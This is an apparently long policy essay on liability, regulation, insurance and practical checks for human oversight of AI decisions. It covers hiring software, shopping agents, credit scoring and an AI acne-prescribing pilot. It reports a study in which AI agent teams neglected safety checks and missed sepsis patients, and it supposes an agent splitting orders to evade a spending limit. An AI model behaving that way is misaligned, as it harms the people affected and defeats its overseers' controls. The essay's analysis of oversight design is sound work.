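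Responsibility is less clear when one company supplies the software and another uses it. Workday sells software that helps employers sort job applications. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023, saying he had applied for at least 80 jobs with employers he believed used Workday and had been turned down every time. American anti-discrimination law covers employers and anyone they delegate an employer's usual functions to.

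In July 2024 the court let Mobley's claim proceed on that basis. The judge distinguished software that applies somebody else's decision from software with real authority. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes the judge as saying that, on Mobley's account, the software was not "simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth". Mondaq's *Mobley v. Workday Court Holds AI Service Providers Could Be Directly Liable* explains that spreadsheets and email don't make their suppliers liable, because employers haven't delegated any responsibility to them.

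The case has grown since then. In June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law and rejected Workday's argument that it couldn't be liable where its customer wouldn't be (Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*). In July she refused to let Workday appeal before the case was over, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

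On 10 November Workday asked the judge to stop applicants from suing it as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine each job separately. It also says applicants describe the same results at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that hadn't. If true, that would help Workday's case, but most job applications fail anyway, so similar rejections can't show whether the software treated older applicants worse. The judge will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

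If Workday wins that argument, a recruiter's click will have protected the vendor by making somebody else the decision-maker and by splitting one large case into thousands of small ones. Epstein Becker Green suggests that vendors may reduce their risk by making sure employers keep control of how they use the tools. A vendor could do this by showing recruiters the whole application and letting them change the criteria. It could also just add a "confirm rejection" button, but that might not be enough. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* notes that the court emphasised the applicants' allegation that decisions were fully automated, without meaningful human oversight.

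Employers can't count on blaming the vendor either. A Connecticut law that took effect on 1 October 2026 bars them from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). But if a contract makes a small employer reimburse a large vendor for any claims, the vendor has less reason to fix its software, even though only the vendor can fix it.

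### Purchases that nobody approved

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't make a contract of its own. But it can make one for its user, as Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains. The relevant law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted. As *Delegating to Machines* words it, the act lets two programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the resulting terms".

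A firm can't get out of a bad purchase just because no human approved it. The act lets individuals, but not companies, cancel a contract made by mistake if the program gave them no chance to avoid the error. An American café whose agent ordered 6,000 napkins would probably have to pay for them. This liability falls directly on the firm that gave the agent its authority, which should make firms careful about letting agents buy things.

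Providers of shopping agents manage their own risk with contract terms, features that prevent errors, and logs of what the agent did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. A confirmation screen may catch a wrong order, and it also gives the provider evidence that the customer agreed to the order.

The main recent court fight over shopping agents was about whether an agent may enter a website at all. Amazon won an early ruling against the maker of an agent that used its customers' accounts (Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026)), but in August 2026 a federal appeals court sent the case back to the lower court. Ballard Spahr (2026) says the appeals ruling may make claims under computer-access laws harder to win when an agent works through the customer's own account and device. The appeals court left room for claims based on a website's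 terms or on negligence and similar wrongs, and it didn't settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

Payment companies are building limits on an agent's authority into the transaction itself. Mastercard launched a system in June 2026 that ties each agent to a verified principal and to spending limits that software can enforce, according to Forkast's *The 9th Circuit's Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum*. Such a limit would cap the cost of an order even if someone had approved it carelessly.

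### Rules that depend on a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A firm may still make them if a contract with that person requires it, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person request human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

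The GDPR's rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing seems to encourage firms to have a person approve decisions without reviewing them, since one click might take a decision outside the rule. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in the SCHUFA case by treating a credit score as an automated decision in itself if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in borrowers' legal protection, because the credit agency could deny having decided anything and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

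A bank can respond by giving its officers time to look at income, savings and the reason for a missed payment, so that a poor score alone no longer decides the application. It can also accept that the decision is automated and offer human review to those who ask. If a review costs €20 and 2% of refused applicants request one, the average cost is 40 cents per refusal. The officer would also hear from the applicant, who may know something the score left out. Review on request doesn't help people who don't ask, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

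If a court looks at what happens in practice, it is less useful for a bank to have an officer simply click to confirm the score's result. But a less honest bank could have its officers approve a few low-scoring applicants more or less at random, so that it could point to cases in which the score hadn't decided the outcome. A court would therefore need to see why the officers had departed from the score.

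It helps if the firm has to produce that evidence. Uber lost over three of the four drivers in Amsterdam because it couldn't show that its reviewers had made a difference. Large fines help too. Even a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fine like Uber's €825 million is worth €825,000, far more than the €10,000 or so that reviewing a year's deactivations for low ratings would have cost. (Reviewing every temporary suspension would have cost much more, and the fine came at least four years after the events, which weakens its effect on a manager who expects to have moved on by then.)

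California's privacy rules define real review more precisely. The reviewer must understand the technology's output, look beyond it and be able to change the result. Firms with such review avoid the duties that begin on 1 January 2027 for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. Other firms using the technology for these decisions must tell people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. One exception is for firms that let people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

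This could make a real review worthwhile for the letting company. Without any lawsuits, a $2 review saves it $1.20 in errors, so avoiding the notices and opt-outs needs to be worth only another 80 cents per application. But a company that doesn't expect anyone to check can avoid them by paying five cents for a click and calling it a review. The definition includes requirements a regulator can check, such as training records and the information on the reviewer's screen. But a regulator can't check every firm, and a reviewer who has all the necessary information may still not read it.

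### Designing software that people can overrule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include AI used in employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it safely and "remain aware" of automation bias. *EU AI Act human oversight* adds that firms using these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

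Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each decision, except that two people must normally confirm a match made by some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. It also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A bank that takes the rule seriously could plant faulty applications, count how many its officers stop, and slow the queue if they miss too many. Another bank could buy the same software, show its officers a slide about automation bias, and give them an override button they have no time to use. *EU AI Act human oversight* gives the example of an override that an officer can use only by escalating the case, which may deter her from using it.

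IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* predicts that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the instructions. That gives developers a reason to write useful instructions, but also a reason to write long ones, because an overseer is then more likely to skip a step and can be blamed for it.

Most firms don't have to comply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Private firms' systems already on the market or in use by those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly. A lender therefore has a reason to install its software before the deadline and avoid redesigning it afterwards. This should be easier with a simple scorecard than with an AI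 agent whose vendor replaces the underlying model every few months.

### Insurance

Insurance can undo part of what liability achieves. If the letting company expects to pay $570 per error, its unreviewed decisions cost it an average of $2.85 per application. If an insurer covers those errors for a fixed premium, review no longer saves the company money, so the company stops reviewing. If the insurer instead cuts the premium by $2.28 per application for using a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, the company again saves more than the $2 it spends on each review.

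Before an insurer discounts a premium for human review, it has to know that the reviewer catches errors. If it asks only whether "a human approves each decision", a firm whose reviewer clicks "approve" without checking also gets the discount. But the insurer pays for the errors that get through, so it loses money when oversight fails, unlike a firm that wants only the appearance of oversight. It could plant errors in its customers' queues to test reviewers, or check the logs and charge more if approvals take two seconds each. It also sees claims from many firms, so it may learn about rare failures that a given firm hasn't yet experienced.

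Some insurers would rather not cover the risks of AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or code, so a policy with this exclusion could still cover an old credit model's mistakes but not an AI agent's. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. A firm whose policy has such an exclusion bears more of the cost of its agents' mistakes, which gives it a reason to check the agents or keep them away from customers. But if the firm cannot afford to compensate the victims of a large mistake, the exclusion mostly hurts them.

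Other insurers sell cover made for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that pays out if an AI tool performs worse than was expected when the cover began. Under such a policy, the letting company would be covered if an update raised the error rate from its usual 0.5% to 3%, but not for the usual errors. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, links insurance to an audit of the customer's AI agents. An auditor can check before the policy starts that a stop button works, but not whether anyone will still be monitoring the agents a year later.

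A firm that promises its insurer human review of every AI decision could lose its cover if the insurer finds from the logs that the review didn't happen. Something similar has happened in cyber insurance. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an electronics company that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had claimed to protect its systems with an extra login check but had used it only on its firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy.

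### Why directors must be people

Company law goes furthest in keeping formal authority with humans. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, the law puts a company's business under the direction of its board and requires every director to be a natural person. British law requires at least one director to be a natural person, and directors must exercise independent judgement. A board may use an AI agent's advice but can't give the agent a vote.

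Directors can delegate a great deal below that level, and these rules don't stop a company from letting software buy stock or set prices. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. The provision doesn't mention software, so a cautious board will want a finance director to present an AI's forecast as her own advice. She may do so without being able to produce the forecast herself or find its mistakes.

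Shareholders can vote a director out or sue him, and he has a reputation to lose, but none of this would deter software. The law, however, puts only light pressure on directors to understand what they approve. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union liable for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without having read the agreement. The next year the state changed its law so that companies could exempt directors from paying damages for mere carelessness.

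Directors remain exposed if they act in bad faith, for instance by making no attempt to monitor a serious risk. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, the same court in 2019 let a shareholder sue the directors because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. A board that let an AI agent run a dangerous plant and never asked for reports might face a similar claim. The board would be much safer legally if it received a monthly report, even if the agent wrote it and the directors approved it in five minutes. Under that arrangement, the agent would have real authority over both the plant and what the board learned about it.

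### Deterring delegation, or rewarding a signature

How liability affects delegation depends on who makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the letting company could also have an employee decide each application from scratch, which costs $8 and leads to errors in 0.05% of cases. If running the software costs almost nothing, the company's total cost per application is:

| Cost to the company of one error | Software alone | Software with real review | Employee alone |
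|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $1.50 | $2.30 | $8.15 |
| $3,000 | $15.00 | $5.00 | $9.50 |
| $20,000 | $100.00 | $22.00 | $18.00 |

The company should use the software alone while an error costs it less than $500, add review between $500 and $12,000, and let the employee decide above that. In this case, liability deters the company from delegating decisions to the software. But if the employee made errors in 1% of cases, twice the software's rate, she would be the most expensive choice in every row, and higher liability would increase the software's advantage. As AI improves, the risk of lawsuits may therefore push firms to automate decisions that it once led them to leave to people.

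Companies have less reason to hand decisions to AI if courts are more lenient towards human mistakes than software mistakes. Suppose the law forgives an employee's honest misjudgement about a tenant but makes the company pay whenever its software is wrong. The company may then keep the employee in charge even though she harms more tenants than the software would.

An employee's signature usually does little to shift liability away from a firm, because employers are generally liable for mistakes their employees make at work. A family wrongly rejected by the letting company can sue it whether or not a clerk signed the decision. A signature protects a firm more when the signer works for a different company, as with Workday's customers, or when a rule is stricter for automated decisions than for human ones. Elish's moral crumple zone is therefore probably most useful to vendors, who can leave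 both the final approval and the blame with a customer.

Lawmakers can make a signature less valuable to firms by applying the same rules with or without it. European trading rules, for example, impose the same controls whether or not a trader authorises the software's orders. If the letting company had to pay $570 per error no matter who had clicked "approve", it would gain nothing from the five-cent click. The $2 review would pay for itself, as would any cheaper check that caught as many errors.

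## What forms of human oversight can last under commercial pressure?

Even if the law doesn't count a click of approval as oversight, the firm still decides what kind of checking to pay for. Reviewing every application costs the letting company $2 per application and saves it $1.20, so it will stop once nobody makes it continue. Checks that take less of people's time are more likely to last. The important questions about each check are how many mistakes it catches, what it costs per decision, and whether a firm that counts only its own losses would pay for it.

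### Asking people about fewer things

Limits set in advance are the cheapest check, because software enforces them and nobody has to review each decision. The letting company could stop its software from rejecting more than 60 applicants a day without a manager's permission. If a bad update made the software reject everybody, it would stop after 60 rejections. But the limit would not catch one family wrongly rejected on an ordinary day. Firms have good reason to keep limits that protect their own money, although Knight Capital had set such a limit and never connected it to its trading program.

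The company could also review only the applications its software is least sure about. Suppose the least certain tenth contains half of the software's mistakes. The error rate in that tenth is then 2.5%, and each $2 review saves the company $6, so it would pay for these reviews even if no law required them. Each review of the remaining applications would save the company only about 67 cents, but about $6.70 if the families' losses are included. So this kind of review can last, but a firm left to itself will review too few cases.

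Selective human review also depends on the software giving low scores to the answers most likely to be wrong. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studied one AI system that answered questions about financial reports and another that scored the answers. Experts graded a batch of answers, and the researchers used those grades to choose a cutoff score above which answers could go out unread. They accepted a cutoff only if there was strong statistical evidence that fewer than 5% of the released answers would be wrong. As the experts graded more answers, the share going out unread rose from 2.5% to about 24%, and about 1.2% of those were wrong. Simpler rules based on consistently high scores either broke the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of the answers.

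Cho and Sun also show that a stricter pass mark doesn't necessarily lower the error rate, so a firm can't ensure safety just by raising the mark. Their guarantee holds only while both AI systems stay the same. A firm whose vendor replaces the model every few months would have to pay its experts to mark a new batch each time.

A threshold based on the amount at stake needs no such calibration. A bank knows the size of each loan in advance, so it can send every loan above £20,000 to an officer. An AI agent that buys supplies could get round a similar rule by splitting a large order into small ones, so the firm has to apply the limit to the total of related orders.

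When an agent takes many steps, a person can approve its plan instead of each step. If a job has 40 steps that each take 30 seconds to check, and the plan takes three minutes to read, approving the plan saves 17 minutes. Claude Code's users were also much more likely to reject a plan than a single command. A firm would probably keep this check out of self-interest, but it doesn't cover anything the plan leaves out.

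### Testing the reviewers

A firm that pays for review can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some. If the letting company slips one faulty file into every hundred, it adds about two cents to the cost of each application. If its reviewer catches 40 of the first 50 planted files, the company can estimate her catch rate at 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. Planting errors may also make her more alert, because people miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare.

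The planted files contain only mistakes that somebody thought of, and a reviewer may learn to recognise the files. A bigger obstacle is that a firm may not want to know how much its reviewers miss. If it found that they caught as little as Anthropic's testers did, it would have to spend more on review or explain to a court why it didn't. Firms that bear the cost of missed errors should want to know anyway, and insurers certainly should, but a firm that keeps reviewers mainly for appearances has a strong reason not to test them.

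Planted errors don't stop reviewers from deferring to the software on real cases, as even experienced radiologists did. To limit that, the firm can have reviewers record their own decisions before they see the software's. They may still change their minds, but the record shows what they would have decided alone.

This is expensive because she has to do the whole job. At the letting company, a decision from scratch costs $8, four times as much as a review. Doing it for a random 2% of applications would cost only 16 cents per application, averaged over all applications. It would protect few families directly, but the company could use the disagreements to find where its software and staff go wrong. I expect firms to keep it only at about that scale.

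### An AI that prescribes acne cream

In October 2026 Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its AI to write first prescriptions for acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and it can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

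Doctors step back in stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes from the company:

- For the first 100 patients, two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
- For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards.
- After that, a doctor reviews a sample, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalates.

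The AI moves to the next stage only if it agrees with the doctors 95% of the time, no patient has suffered a serious adverse event, and the state consents in writing. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews of the AI's first unsupervised prescriptions, then weekly samples, but the company describes reviews at least weekly, then a 10% sample each month.

Suppose the AI gets 1% of prescriptions wrong. If doctors review n of them at random and recognise every mistake, the chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The right-hand column shows the chance if they recognise only half of the mistakes they see:

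| Prescriptions reviewed | Doctors recognise every mistake | Doctors recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 500 | 99% | 92% |

So even perfect reviewers have a 37% chance of seeing no mistakes among the first 100 patients. Among the first 500, they will almost certainly see at least one.

Afterwards, how quickly doctors find a mistake depends on how many prescriptions the service writes. If it writes 1,000 a month, doctors reviewing a 10% sample check 300 in three months, which gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. By then the AI has written about 30 wrong prescriptions. If it writes 200 a month, checking 300 would take 15 months, longer than the pilot. The chance of finding a mistake depends on the number of prescriptions checked and hardly at all on the percentage, so a minimum number of reviews would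 be a better rule for a small service.

The 95% target is a rough test with 100 patients. An AI that doctors would disagree with 8% of the time has about an 18% chance of passing, while one they would disagree with 4% of the time, close to the company's own figure, has about a 21% chance of failing. Testing the larger group distinguishes between the two much more reliably. The target for serious harm is an even weaker test, because if one patient in 1,000 suffered a serious reaction, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among 500 patients.

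The doctors' agreement with the AI doesn't prove that its prescriptions are right. According to the company, the doctors review a prescription that the AI has already written, so they may defer to it. The 95% agreement rate would be better evidence if they wrote their own prescriptions first, which would add little work for 100 patients.

The doctors have to step back because reviewing every case costs too much. At $150 an hour, a doctor who spends two minutes on a case costs $5, about what a patient pays for a month, and two doctors cost $10. Tomašev and colleagues note that close monitoring can make a human cheaper than an AI in high-consequence work. Nolla's AI is already in that position with two reviewers, since one doctor could have written the prescription. Having one doctor review a 10% sample brings the average cost down to about 50 cents per case. Nolla can afford that, and might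 keep paying it voluntarily, because it needs to find mistakes before patients sue over them.

The state has strengthened that motive. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the service and bars it from using its terms of use to disclaim liability for harm. The AI's authority to prescribe also lapses after 12 months if nobody acts, whereas most firms' software keeps its authority until somebody removes it.

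### Machines that check machines

A second AI system can check every decision for a fraction of what a person costs, so firms will keep this check even if no one requires it. It can also work better than a person, as Anthropic's automated check did on the planted commands.

The main weakness is that two systems can miss the same mistakes. Suppose the letting company's software is wrong about 50 applicants in 10,000, and a checker misses one mistake in ten. If the checker is equally likely to miss any kind of mistake, five get through. But if both systems learned from similar data and neither can detect half of the mistakes, those 25 get through, plus two or three of the others. The company can estimate how many get through only by having people check some of the decisions that both systems passed.

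Checking can also fail because no agent treats the whole job as its own. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager split it among eight coders, all copies of the same model.

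Teams built less safe programs than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. In a test group with 28 sepsis patients, that means missing 16 or 17 more of them. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent models and 5 points or less with two less capable ones.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, whether the coders reviewed each other, each had a dedicated reviewer, or the manager reviewed everything. Neither did telling the reviewers to look for safety problems. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they noticed it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

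Naming one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change anyone's code, worked for three of the five models but had uneven results for the other two. The most reliable fix was to name a lead and also have the manager give every coder a written safety specification. Doing both again worked best on a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, but it closed only part of the gap for one model, and the three behaviours explained less than on the first task. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

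The only expense of a safety lead is some computing, which should help it last. But the lead also changes the result. A program that catches more sepsis treats more patients, at $4,000 each, so a hospital that considered only its budget might prefer the team without a lead. The lead is also an AI, with whatever blind spots the other agents have. It helps human oversight because a manager knows which agent to question about safety and can plant a fault to see if that agent finds it.

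### Keeping the ability to take the work back

All of these checks are useful only if the firm can act on the problems they find. If an audit shows that the bank's loan software has gone wrong, the bank needs people who can judge loans, a way to turn off the software while it keeps operating, or another supplier.

Suppose the bank that kept two loan officers considers paying eight more to stay in practice, at £50,000 a year each. About once in ten years it will have to switch the software off for a month. Without the extra officers, that month would cost the bank £3 million and its customers £2 million. The officers cost £400,000 a year and prevent an average annual loss of £500,000, but only £300,000 of that is the bank's, so it lets them go. The manager who decides may care even less, because if she expects to stay for three years, there is a 73% chance that the software won't have to be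 switched off while she is there.

Other firms' choices can weaken the motive further. If every bank uses the same software and it fails everywhere at once, customers can't switch to an unaffected bank, and each bank can tell its regulator that nobody was prepared.

Keeping the extra officers has a much lower net cost if they do useful work in the meantime. They could decide the uncertain applications and record their own judgement on a random sample of the rest. Besides providing measurement, the random sample helps them keep their skill, because an officer who sees only strange cases may forget what an ordinary good loan looks like.

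A shutdown plan needs testing too. The bank could turn the software off for one afternoon every three months and count how many applications its staff clear. Firms put off such tests because they are certain to lose business during them and may not benefit. Managers also find it awkward to discover that their staff can clear almost no applications without the software.

The bank has to give a second supplier some live cases, or it won't know whether that supplier's product works at the bank. It has to pay for two connections and two sets of tests, and may lose a discount for buying everything from one supplier. Having a second supplier may also add less safety than it seems, since both suppliers can build their products on the same underlying model.

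Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, builds the fallback into every decision by having the firm blend the AI's recommendation with one from an older, separately validated process. The AI's weight rises as its record improves, and depends mainly on checked results rather than its stated confidence. If the AI recommends ordering 150 garden chairs, the old process recommends 100, and the AI has a weight of 60%, the shop orders 130. In Dixon's simulations, this method did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but a simpler rule that relied more on the old process did better when the AI was persistently poor.

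These simulations score each policy by an objective that Dixon chose, so they don't show that a firm would earn more. The method also suits orders and investments, which a firm can adjust by degrees, but not all-or-nothing decisions such as dismissing an employee. The method's practical advantage is that the old process stays in daily use, so the firm will notice when it stops working.

### Must a person approve, or only be able to step in?

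Some people want the law to require a human's approval before certain decisions take effect. Doctors responded this way to Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" and that patients are at risk without a physician's oversight. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board urged Utah to suspend the pilot, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*.

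The best argument for requiring human approval before an AI agent acts is that later review can come too late. A monthly audit can improve next month's prescriptions, but it doesn't help the patient who already took the wrong drug. For the same reason, Europe's platform directive requires a human decision before a driver loses an account. This approach depends on regulators listing the decisions that require approval, specifying who is qualified to give it, and making sure firms employ enough of those people.

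Others want people to be able to watch, intervene and stop the system without approving each decision. Utah's officials defend the renewals pilot as a way to cut costs, reduce missed medication and relieve overworked rural doctors, and all three benefits shrink if a doctor must approve every renewal. Anthropic took a similar view when it stopped asking programmers to approve each command by default. In uncertain conditions, Tomašev and colleagues prefer that people intervene when a problem arises rather than at fixed checkpoints, although they want stricter controls on irreversible actions. This approach depends on regulators requiring logs, alerts, limits and tested shutdowns, and having the power to suspend a system themselves.

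Being able to intervene does little good if the system acts much faster than a person can react. If an agent sends 1,000 emails a minute and someone takes ten minutes to notice a mistake, 10,000 customers will have received it, compared with about 17 if the agent were limited to 100 emails an hour. Anyone who proposes letting people intervene instead of requiring their approval in advance should therefore have to say how much harm the system can do before a person reacts.

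Human approval can also become a formality. In later phases of the renewals pilot, the AI will decide alone, but a Doctronic physician will still be listed as the prescriber, according to Drug Topics (2026). The company has accepted that it and its physicians are liable for any problems, so patients will know whom to sue, but the name on the prescription won't mean that a doctor considered their case.

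Much of the disagreement depends on whether a harm can be undone and whether approval would have caught it. Permanent dismissals are rare and hard to reverse, so a required interview and decision seems justified. Permanently requiring a doctor's approval for acne cream would probably end the $4.99 service and leave some patients without treatment again. For cases in between, a regulator could require a result instead of a procedure, such as stopping 80% of planted errors before they do harm. The firm could use people, software or both. The regulator would have to plant the errors itself or pay somebody independent to do it, because a firm that wrote its own test would be tempted to make it easy.
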